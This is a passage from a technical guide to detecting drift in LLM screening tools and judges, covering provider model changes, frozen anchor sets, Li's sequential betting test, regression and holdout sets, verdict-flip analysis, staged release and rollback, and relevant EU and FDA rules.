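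A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but misses more changes. *KAISEN* (2026) simulated a shift in models that predict disease, with 48 runs at each setting. At the lowest alarm level, the CUSUM chart detected the shift in 41 runs and gave at least one false alarm in 11. Doubling the level cut the runs with false alarms to three, but the chart detected the shift in only 38 runs and took about twice as long on average to do so. Some newer methods, such as Li's detector and the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), control false alarms even when a team checks continuously.

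An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the tool may not be at fault. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which reviewers label sampled conversations without seeing the judge's labels. If agreement falls too far, the team examines both the reviewers and the judge. Because false positives push up its breach rate, Pinterest checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. Staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential positives to policy experts.

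### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix compares its judges with human raters instead of using a fixed limit. Each week during the experiment, it sampled about 300 explanations from those that had passed immediately, passed after revision or failed permanently. It favoured newer titles, where it expected problems to appear first, and kept the proportions the same each week. At least three people rated each explanation, and Netflix treated the majority label as correct.

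Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and each rater against that label. The judge triggers an alert if its score on any measure is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. The team also applies this rule separately to new titles. No alert fired during the five-week test, which is mildly reassuring about the judges but doesn't show that the check would detect a real decline.

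The limit moves because some weeks are harder than others. If the explanations are ambiguous, the raters disagree more and the judge gets more leeway. But one careless rater has the same effect:

| Scores of the three raters | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest acceptable score for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.95, 0.88, 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.10 | about 0.66 |

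A tool that scored 0.70 would trigger an alert in the first week but not in the second. Three raters give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the alert limit can move a lot even when the items are equally difficult.

The rule can also be too strict, because each rater helps decide the majority label and the judge doesn't. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time on pass-or-fail questions, and their mistakes are independent. Each rater matches the majority 84% of the time, but the judge matches it only 74% of the time. If the raters' scores are close together, an equally accurate judge could trigger an alert.

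A team that adopts the check can correct for both problems. It can score each rater against the majority of the others, which takes at least four raters to avoid ties, and estimate the raters' spread from several weeks of data combined. It should also set a minimum score that applies however much the raters disagree.

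## How can a team tell whether the tool, the items or the standard has moved?

When flags suddenly rise or overrides fall, a team can rarely tell from the weekly figures whether the tool, the items or the standard has moved. A wrong guess can do damage if, for instance, the team rewrites a prompt that worked well when the figures changed only because a new kind of manuscript had started to arrive. To find the cause, the team has to check one of the three while keeping the other two fixed.

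### Changes the team did not make

Most teams use a model hosted by another company, so their tool can change without anyone on the team touching it. By November 2023, OpenAI had twice updated the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo", and developers who used that name got the new version automatically.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how model updates affect a moderation tool. They had five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label 1,000 online comments and 174 software discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that contained two examples. An update can therefore change which prompt is best. Across all model pairs, prompts and datasets,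 the newer model was less accurate in about 59% of comparisons.

These models are long out of date, and accuracy is a poor measure for the comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic, so a tool that passed every comment would have been more accurate than any combination tested. The individual errors are more informative. On the software discussions, 90% of the verdicts that went from right to wrong were on toxic discussions, which made up less than half of the set, so the errors the updates added were mostly misses, the kind a team is least likely to see. In about 64% of the cases where a verdict became wrong, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeat runs, so an audit focused on borderline items could easily have overlooked them.

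*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found large changes in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour over several months, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the 2023 study compared openly different versions. It is therefore good evidence that a new version can behave differently, but no evidence that a provider secretly changed an old one.

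A model can also give worse answers when nobody has replaced it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers and software that run Claude, its family of models. From 5 August 2025, the first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally inserted odd characters, such as Thai words in an English answer. The third could make the model discard the most probable next word.

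Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints led the company to investigate. According to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

A customer would have struggled to detect the first fault. If a team had sent 200 test items while the fault affected 0.8% of requests, only one or two would have reached the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky": later requests tended to return to the same server, so one customer could have had many bad answers and another none. For customers who used the same model through Amazon, misrouting never rose above 0.18% of requests, so the log should record which company's service handled each item as well as the model version.

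### Detecting a silent change from outside

Researchers have recently found cheap ways to notice that a model has changed. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider offers a particular model. They asked for one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, with none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

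No provider confirmed any of the 37. Two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method also needs those probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reached through one large gateway returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. For example, a prompt might produce "yes" and "no" about equally often one week, and only "yes" the next. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five such prompts for each, and found lasting changes on eight. Most of the endpoints were low-priced, so the rate may differ for the services that screening teams use. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

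One of the eight changes matched a public notice. A hosting company, Together AI, had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Anyone who requested the first model by its full name and version number would have received answers from the second.

Leshin and colleagues' monitor uses a fixed set of prompts and sends 800 short requests per check. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A small change in the randomness setting took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, one provider confirmed that a change the monitor had flagged coincided with a move to other hardware after a machine failed. Three of the four researchers work for the company that runs the monitor.

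These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the tool now makes more mistakes, because they are designed to detect differences that might not affect any screening verdict. An alarm is a good reason to test the tool on real cases straight away.

### What pinning a version prevents

To pin a version, a team requests a specific release, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, instead of a general name that the provider can reassign to a newer model.

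| Change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The provider moves the general name to a newer model | Yes |
| The provider retires the pinned version | No, the team has to switch |
| The provider redirects the pinned name to another model | No |
| The provider changes its hardware or serving software | No |
| A fault degrades the provider's answers | No |
| Someone on the team edits the prompt, a rule or the threshold | No |

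Pinning is still worth doing because it replaces the most obvious kind of silent change with a dated decision by the team. But the team can't put that decision off forever. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested were already due for retirement in 2024. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid retirement and redirection, though the model's verdicts may still change when the team updates the serving software.

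### Fixed items with frozen labels

An anchor set lets a team check the tool separately from the items and the standard. The items and their human labels never change, so any change in the gap between the tool's scores and those labels must come from the tool.

This works only if the anchors pass through the same prompt, rules and provider as live items, preferably mixed in with them. The team also has to avoid using the anchors to revise the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt will gradually fit the anchors, and the tool will look stable on them while it gets worse on other items.

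A random set of 200 items from the invented organisation would contain only about six breaches. A more useful set might have 100 breaches and 100 acceptable items, including some misses from past audits. Anchors chosen this way can't provide an estimate of the tool's sensitivity on live items, but they can show whether the tool has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues note that even an unchanged model can give slightly different probabilities for the same request, depending on which other requests the server is handling. The team should therefore score each anchor several times at the start to learn how much the results normally vary.

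The anchor set is also useful when a model is retired and the team has to choose a new one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends testing the replacement on frozen anchors before it scores anything that matters. If its scores are all higher or lower by a similar amount, the team can adjust them. If the items rank in a different order, the team needs to rescore the old items. If the new model doesn't separate good items from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it. Newer models are not consistently stricter or more lenient, so the team can't predict which way the scores will move.

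### Li's method: betting that the tool has changed

A team that retests its anchors after every new score accumulates false alarms, just as one that tests its figures every week does. Li's method lets the team check as often as it likes without this problem, and tell whether the tool or the live items have changed.

Li designed the method for a judge that scores a chatbot's answers. In screening, the tool takes the place of the judge, and the incoming items take the place of the answers. It works like this:

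1. Before monitoring starts, the tool scores every anchor, and the team records the average gap between those scores and the human labels.
2. After every few live items, software picks an anchor at random and the current tool scores it again.
3. The software bets imaginary money that the tool has changed. One stake grows if scores have fallen and another grows if they have risen. Both start at 1.
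4. A second set of bets watches the live items for a fall in quality.
5. When a stake passes its limit, the software raises an alarm, and a waiting window determines which side to blame.

The gap for each rescored anchor is put on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (tool's score − human label + 1) / 2

The stake on a fall in scores then changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (q₀ − g))

Here q₀ is the average g at the start and λ is the size of the bet. The software must set λ before the next score arrives, using only earlier results, and must keep it small enough that the stake can't become negative. The formula for the stake on a rise is the same, with q₀ and g swapped.

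Suppose that the tool's score is the probability of a breach, and that the human label is 1 for a breach and 0 for an acceptable item. The tool's scores originally averaged the same as the labels, so q₀ is 0.5. For simplicity, λ stays at 1. The tool has now become more lenient:

| Rescored anchor | Human label | Tool's score | g | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
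| Second | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.57 |

With two stakes and a false-alarm limit of 10%, the alarm sounds when a stake reaches 20. If every multiplier were 1.1, the stake would pass 20 after 32 anchors, which would take 160 live items at one anchor every five live items.

If the tool hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By a standard result in probability, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. With two stakes, the chance that either reaches 20 is at most one in ten, however often the team looks and however long it continues.

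The tool also scores the live items, so if it becomes harsher, they will seem to have got worse, and the live alarm may sound before the anchor alarm. Li's rule is therefore to wait for a set number of items after a live alarm before deciding what changed. If the anchor alarm sounds before or during that wait, the team attributes the change to the tool, and otherwise to the items. With a window of 300 items, a live alarm at item 600 would mean waiting until item 900.

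When both the tool and the items have changed, the method can identify only the change in the tool, because the team can no longer trust the tool's live scores. The team then has to restore or recalibrate the tool and check the items again.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after item 300. In the first test, this change was the switch to a slightly more lenient version of Gemini described earlier. The table shows how many of 60 runs detected this:

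| Anchors | One rescored every | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

Li increased the number of anchors and the rate of rescoring together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. But the rate must matter a great deal, because in the 900 items after the change, the sparsest schedule rescored 45 anchors and the densest rescored 180. Even with the densest schedule, the typical delay was about 500 items for the chatbot answers and 555 for the summaries. Another comparison in the paper gives 97% instead of 100% for the chatbot answers, probably because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm sounded before the change.

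Li compared the betting method with a rolling test, which repeatedly checks the latest scores against the usual 5% limit. The rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries, compared with 3% for the betting method. A method related to the CUSUM chart, calibrated on extra unchanged streams, had few false alarms but detected the new version in only 8% of runs for chatbot answers and 40% for summaries.

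The lenient version was not a hard test of the waiting window, since the live bets looked only for falling scores. Li therefore also gave the same model a stricter prompt. In half of these 120 runs per dataset, the live items got worse as well. With 200 anchors, the method wrongly blamed the live items in this many runs:

| Waiting window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
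| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Waiting longer helped and had little downside except the delay. Having too few anchors was a much bigger problem. In a test with an artificial drop in scores, a window of 50 and only 50 anchors, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the live items in 48 of 60 runs with chatbot answers and 58 of 60 with summaries. A team that acted on those alarms would have looked for a problem in its items while the faulty tool kept running.

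These results are promising, but they come from a single-author paper that used simulated streams, in which each item's scores were collected in advance and replayed in different orders. The 60 runs therefore all test the method on the same version change. The simulations also left out the ordinary variation of a live service and intermittent faults like Anthropic's.

The method can also miss a change that doesn't change the average score. On the correctness criterion, the new Gemini version's average score for the chatbot answers was only 0.008 lower than the old version's, but the two versions gave the same score to just 70% of the answers. A screening tool could similarly add misses and false flags in equal numbers. Running separate bets on the anchors in breach and the acceptable ones would help, but the alarm limit would have to rise from 20 to 40. Li also pools anchors across topics,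 so a change that affects only one kind of item, such as clinical trials, would take longer to detect.

For the invented organisation, rescoring one anchor after every five items would add 20% to the number of items the model screens. If a change took 500 items to detect, as it typically did for the chatbot answers, the alarm would sound within two days, without anyone having to label new items.

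### Testing the reviewers on old cases

Comparing the tool's scores with the old labels on frozen anchors can't reveal standard drift, because neither changes when reviewers become more lenient. To detect it, reviewers can label some of the anchors again under the blind procedure described earlier. Any difference between the new and old labels then comes from the reviewers or the guidance they follow.

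Suppose reviewers relabel 200 anchors, half of them breaches, and change 20 labels. If the standard hasn't changed, about ten labels should move in each direction. If 15 move from breach to acceptable and five move the other way, that is reasonable evidence that reviewers have become more lenient, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

The team can also spread the work out by adding a few old cases to each week's queue. In principle, Li's betting formula works here too, with the new human label in place of the tool's score. If the labels kept changing at the same rates, the stake would reach 20 after about 230 relabelled items, which would take more than five months at ten a week. A large shift in the standard would show up much sooner, but a team can't expect to catch a small one quickly.

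The relabelling should follow the same procedure as the original labelling. If two reviewers discussed each anchor the first time and one reviewer works alone the second time, the difference in procedure could look like drift.

### Reading the signals together

The team now has three kinds of evidence: the tool's scores on the anchors, the reviewers' new labels on the same anchors, and the figures from live items. In the table, "steady" means the team has found no change larger than ordinary variation.

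| Tool on the anchors | Reviewers on the anchors | Live figures | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Breach rate or mix of items has changed | The items have moved | Which kinds of item are new or more common |
| Changed | Steady | Anything | The tool has moved | Recent edits, the model version and the provider's notices |
| Steady | Changed | Overrides have changed | The standard has moved | Whether anyone approved the change |
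| Changed | Changed in the same direction | Overrides may look normal | The tool and the standard have moved together | Edits to guidance that both follow |
| Changed | Changed in the opposite direction | Overrides have probably risen | The tool and the standard have moved apart | Whether a revision reached only one of them |
| Steady | Steady | Overrides have fallen, but the breach rate in blind audits hasn't changed | Reviewers may be deferring to the tool | Blind and ordinary decisions on flagged items |

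The journal that added three exceptions for data available on request belongs in the fourth row, because its tool and its reviewers moved together.

The table gives the most likely explanation, but more than one thing can change at once. A change in the tool makes the live flag rate and precision hard to interpret, so the team may not notice a change in the items until it has accounted for the tool's change. If the old version is still available, the team can run both versions on the same recent items. Any difference between their verdicts comes from the tool, and any change that still appears with the old version comes from the items or the reviewers.

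The first row is also less certain than it looks. If a journal opens a clinical section and the anchors contain no clinical papers, the tool could be failing on those papers while its anchor scores stay steady. So the tool may need a fix even when the items have moved.

### Frozen anchors or fresh ones

Anchors get less useful with age. New kinds of manuscript appear that the set doesn't cover, and the organisation may deliberately change its standard, in which case correct verdicts will count as mistakes against the old labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors against the current standard from time to time and then starting a new baseline, but leaves open how often to do this and by what rules.

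Refreshing the baseline has a serious drawback, because any earlier drift then counts as normal. If the journal had relabelled its anchors in June, the 24 manuscripts that both the tool and the reviewers had stopped counting as breaches would no longer have shown up anywhere.

A team can keep both a frozen set of items and a refreshed one. The frozen set stays the same for as long as the tool is in use, while the refreshed set gains recent items every few months and loses some of its oldest. When the team swaps items, it should score the outgoing and incoming ones with the same version of the tool, so that it doesn't mistake harder items for a worse tool. If performance declines only on the refreshed set, the tool probably performs poorly on recent kinds of item. If results on the frozen set have changed a lot while those on the refreshed set have always looked steady, repeated refreshing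 has probably hidden a slow change.

Splitting 200 anchors between the two sets would weaken both, judging by Li's results with smaller sets. Labelling two sets of 200 would take about 33 hours at the start, plus some hours at each refresh.

The frozen set can also remain usable after an approved change to the standard if the team keeps each original label and adds a second one, with the date and the decision that justified it. At the journal, updating the nine labels affected by the approved exception would raise the tool's matches in June from 160 to 169 of the 200 manuscripts. Of the remaining 31 mismatches, 16 already existed in January and 15 come from the unapproved exceptions.

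## How should a change be tested, released and reversed?

Suppose the invented organisation wants to add the rule drafted earlier, which exempts papers without data from the data statement check unless they report a simulation. The team still has to find out what else the rule changes. A careful release might go like this:

| Stage | Time | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | An hour | An edit aimed at the wrong cause |
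| Regression set | Same day | An old fix that the edit undoes |
| Untouched test set | Same day | A gain that exists only on the cases used to write the edit |
| Silent run beside the live version | One week | Changed verdicts on current manuscripts |
| Partial release | One week | Effects on reviewers and authors |
| Full release, with the old version ready | | Problems that are rare or slow to appear |

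Most of these steps come from ordinary software engineering. No published study seems to have measured how much each step helps with a screening tool, so the order and timings are only a sensible starting point.

### A written reason and a regression set

Before anyone runs the new prompt, the team writes down the error category it addresses, the verdicts that should change, the verdicts that should not, and the results that would block the release. Here, theoretical papers should start to pass, while simulation studies and papers that reanalyse published data should still need a statement. Writing these down first makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

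The regression set holds cases that the tool must still handle correctly after every change. Commey recommends keeping 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, under version control with the prompt. For this edit, the set needs some of the 24 wrongly flagged theoretical papers, preferably ones not used to write the rule, and some simulation and reanalysis papers that the tool flagged correctly.

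The team can't require every stored case to keep its correct verdict. In their study of toxicity screening, Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual verdicts went from right to wrong when the model changed. At that rate, about 11 of every 100 correctly handled cases would fail at each model update, and the team could never release an update. Ma and colleagues suggest testing groups of similar cases instead, with a limit for each group. A reasonable compromise is to require a pass on a few serious cases, such as a dangerous breach that the tool once missed, and to set a minimum score for each remaining category.

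### Growing the test cases with the prompt

A regression set made only from logged errors can't cover mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tested a system that helps people look for such cases while they write a prompt. A model generates inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. When the user marks a response as wrong, the system asks for a reason and generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a revised prompt, adds all the labelled cases to the test set, and shows the old and new responses side by side.

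Sixteen university students each wrote two moderation prompts, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews. They used the full system for one and a plain prompt editor for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. Lee and Kahng varied the order and which system was used for which task. Afterwards, each student labelled 20 real posts that had not been used in writing the prompts, eight of them deliberately borderline.

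| | Plain editor | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the final test set | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Saved versions of the prompt | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Words in the final prompt | 81 | 111 |
| Test cases that exposed a failure | 27% | 52% |
| F1 against the student's own labels | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but its cause is unclear. The plain editor offered neither generated cases nor suggested revisions, so the gain may have come from the suggestions rather than the larger test set. The students also labelled the 20 posts after using the system, which could have changed their idea of an acceptable post.

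Lee and Kahng also ran simulations in which fixed rules stood in for the user, which removes that second problem. One round with the full system raised accuracy on the held-out posts from 40% to 50%, and over eight rounds accuracy levelled off at about 59%. Without the reasons and the similar cases, one round raised it to only 43%. This suggests that checking a reason on similar cases helps produce a better rule, though the simulated users, unlike real reviewers, never changed their minds.

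When a test set grows, the team has to rerun earlier versions of the tool on the whole set before comparing their scores, because the new cases may be harder.

### Why a reused test set flatters the tool

The team also needs labelled cases that it never uses to write, revise or choose a prompt. Suppose it tries 20 prompts, each correct on 90% of all manuscripts, and scores them on the same 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 95% on average. The team will choose that prompt and expect a five-point improvement that doesn't exist.

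Variants of one prompt usually fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the gain from luck. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, that gain would be about half as large. But an automatic optimiser can easily try more than 20 prompts, and because it revises each one in response to earlier scores, it can fit the quirks of the test cases much more closely than random variation would.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared accuracy gains on the cases used to choose a prompt with gains on untouched cases. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Across 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on the untouched ones. On one legal task, a new prompt raised accuracy from 76% to 96% on the 25 cases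 used to choose it, but it got only one more of the 49 untouched cases right than the old prompt did.

In a separate run, Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser the test cases as feedback. Accuracy on those 64 cases reached 95%, compared with 73% when the optimiser didn't see them. A team that looks briefly at its test failures before the next edit is also using test cases as feedback, though to a lesser degree.

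The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt first, then score it once on the untouched set. Once anyone has read the failures from that set, those cases can join the regression set, and newly labelled manuscripts from the audit sample can replace them. A larger set also helps. With 1,000 cases instead of 100, the best of the 20 prompts would gain less than two points by luck.

Fresh labels are expensive, however, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reuse a test set safely by revealing less about it. Analysts work freely on one set of cases, but only a program can access the test set. If a result is similar on both sets, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, it returns a score with random noise added. Analysts can use this "reusable holdout" to check a huge number of results, provided that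 they don't overfit too often.

A screening team can use a simpler method from the same paper. Whoever keeps the reserved cases tests each candidate and reports only whether it met a limit agreed beforehand. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. So however the team responds to the answers, the chance of a misleading result is at most 1,024 times what it would be with a fresh set of cases.

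Whether that is good enough depends on the number of reserved cases. With 1,000 cases, a prompt that is right 90% of the time has less than one chance in ten million of scoring 95% or more. Even multiplied by 1,024, that chance is below one in 9,000. With 100 cases, the chance for a single prompt is about 6%, so the guarantee is worthless, and a team with so few reserved cases should replace them often. The guarantee also offers no protection if future manuscripts differ from the reserved ones.

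### Forty changed verdicts and the same accuracy

In a silent run, the new version screens live items alongside the current one, but reviewers and authors see only the current version's verdicts. The team then looks for verdict flips, items on which the two versions disagree. Suppose that in one week they disagree on 40 of 2,300 manuscripts, and reviewers read all 40:

| Kind of manuscript | Wrong verdict became right | Right verdict became wrong |
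|---|---|---|
| Theoretical papers without data | 14 | 0 |
| Simulation studies that lack a statement | 0 | 8 |
| Reanalyses of published data that lack a statement | 0 | 7 |
| Acceptable papers of other kinds | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The two versions are right on the same number of manuscripts, because the new one makes 15 fewer false flags overall but misses 15 more breaches. Of the week's manuscripts, about 69 are in breach. The current version catches 62 of them and the new one catches 47, so sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 68%. A release rule that required only that accuracy not fall would have allowed this edit. Judging by the verdicts that changed, the cause seems to be that the model exempts any paper that collects no data of its own.

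Reading the flips, the manuscripts on which the two versions disagree, is an unusually efficient way to compare the versions. Manuscripts on which they agree can't affect the difference in performance, because both versions are right or both are wrong. At five minutes each, the 40 flips take a little over three hours to read, whereas labelling all 2,300 manuscripts would take about 190. Reviewers also see new misses that would never reach the error log after release. They shouldn't know which version gave which verdict, and the team should mix in some manuscripts on which the versions agree.

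Large offsetting changes are common. In the legal task that Mitra and Mahmud tested, 13 of 49 outcomes changed for one model and 17 of 49 for the other, but the number of correct outcomes changed by only one for each model. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change.

Accuracy can rise while the number of correct answers falls. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software for testing a video model, reports a revision that raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, counting only tests that gave a clear verdict. The number of those tests fell from 470 to 442, while the number with a correct verdict fell from 228 to 226. A screening tool could show the same false improvement if a new version sent more of the difficult items to people and the team scored only the rest.

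Some flips would occur without any edit. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times each on the same items, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the judge and the test. The team should run the current version twice on the same manuscripts and count how often the verdict differs. If it differs on 0.5% of manuscripts, about 11 or 12 of the 40 flips are probably noise, which could account for the whole last row of the table.

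A flip rate calculated over all items can also hide the damage. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a "negative flip" and divides the number of negative flips by all items. In the example, that gives 20 of 2,300, or 0.9%. But the new version misses 15 of the 62 breaches that the current version caught, or 24%. Reporting the flips among breaches separately is safer.

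Software that could predict which items were likely to go wrong would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals for this on small open models, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best signal varied with the task and the update. Most of these signals also require access to the model's internals, which a team using a hosted service doesn't have. A team also can't assume that a minor upgrade needs less checking, because *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

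For now, people have to read the cases whose outcomes flipped. In this case they would send the rule back for rewriting, and the list of flipped cases would help whoever revises it. In a small experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, an optimiser given such a list changed fewer outcomes per revision (3.1 of 25 instead of 5.2), but accuracy on untouched cases fell with or without the list.

Even a week with no sign of harm would be weak evidence that the change was completely harmless, because a drop of 1.5 percentage points in sensitivity would add only about one miss.

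### Comparing with the original as well as the last version

The comparison with the current version isolates the effect of this edit, but it can't reveal a series of small losses like the ten updates that each lost 1.5 points. The team therefore also needs a limit on the total change since the original version. It can apply both limits to the same stored cases, for example by allowing a loss of 2 points from the current version and 3 from the original.

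This requires the original to remain available. If its provider retires the model, the team can still use the original's saved verdicts but can't get its verdicts on new cases, so it is worth running the original on a large and varied set before then. When the owner of the standard approves a change that makes some original verdicts wrong, the team should add new labels for those cases, as it does for frozen anchors, and keep the same starting point.

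### One change at a time, or a bridging sample

If the organisation revises its prompt and its reviewer guidance in the same week, and the tool's agreement with reviewers rises from 90% to 93%, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers' decisions may have become more like the tool's. The usual solution is to change the guidance first, let reviewers apply it for a few weeks, and then revise the tool against their new labels.

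If both have to change together, perhaps because a new policy takes effect on a fixed date, the team needs a bridging sample. This is a set of items that reviewers label under the old and the new guidance, and that both versions of the tool screen. With 200 manuscripts, the results might be:

| Verdicts that match the reviewers' labels | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the tool | 180 | 168 |
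| New version of the tool | 170 | 186 |

Without the bridging sample, the team would see only the rise from 180 to 186 matches. The table shows that the new guidance alone would have reduced the old tool's matches by 12, and that the new version matches 18 more of the new labels than the old tool does. The new version also matches the old standard less well than the old tool, so releasing it before the policy took effect would have been a mistake.

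The sample also lets the team compare figures from before and after the change. If reviewers find 30 breaches in it under the old guidance and 24 under the new, the team should expect the reported breach rate to fall by about a fifth even if authors behave as before. Reviewers can't easily forget guidance they have just learned, so either separate groups should label the sample under each version, or the same people should finish labelling it under the old guidance before they read the new.

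### Partial release and rollback

Once the rewritten rule has passed the silent run, it can start making real decisions on a random tenth of manuscripts. That is about 230 a week, of which only seven are in breach, too few to measure sensitivity. The partial release can reveal problems that a silent run can't, such as reviewers misunderstanding a newly worded reason for a flag, or a fault in how the software sends flags to them. The team should assign each manuscript to one version and keep it there, so that an author who resubmits doesn't get a different verdict by chance.

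Before the release, the team also decides what would make it return to the current version. One condition might be a doubling of the flag rate. The current version would flag about 17 of the 230 manuscripts, so 35 flags would be far outside ordinary variation. Another condition might be a single dangerous breach that the new version misses but the current one would have caught.

A team can reverse a change quickly only if it has stored the prompt, rules, threshold, model version and guidance together as one release. Restoring last month's prompt with this month's threshold would create a combination nobody has tested. It is also worth rehearsing the reversal by restoring the old version and checking that it gives the same verdicts as before on the stored cases. The team can't fully reverse the change if the provider has retired the old model.

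Restoring the old version doesn't undo decisions already made with the new one. The team should run the old version on everything the new one screened and have reviewers read the items where the two versions' results differ, starting with those the new version passed. A journal can still stop a manuscript that is in peer review, but a published article may need a correction or a retraction.

### What the law requires

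Few screening tools of the kind described here are legally required to follow such a sequence. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. If such a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. A tool that automatically adds its own past verdicts to its prompt comes close to this description. It is less clear whether a tool "continues to learn" when people revise its prompt by hand.

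Article 72 is broader, requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The European Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. That group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies.

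A tool that filters job applications is therefore likely to be covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include manuscript checks, post moderation or abstract screening for systematic reviews, though other laws may apply, such as the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The plans are optional and cover only medical devices, such as software that flags possible tumours on a scan. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for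 changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

Teams not covered by these rules can use the same idea. A journal could agree in advance that the person who maintains the prompt may add examples after running the standard tests, but any new exception needs the editor-in-chief's approval.

### When waiting does harm

The full sequence takes a little over two weeks, during which a known error continues. At the publisher that logged 60 errors in a month, the tool was passing about 20 trials a month that their authors had registered too late, so about ten more would get through during two weeks of testing. For the false flags on theoretical papers, the same delay would lead to about 12 unnecessary reviews, or one hour of work. The wait is clearly worthwhile for the theoretical papers, but not obviously so for the trials.

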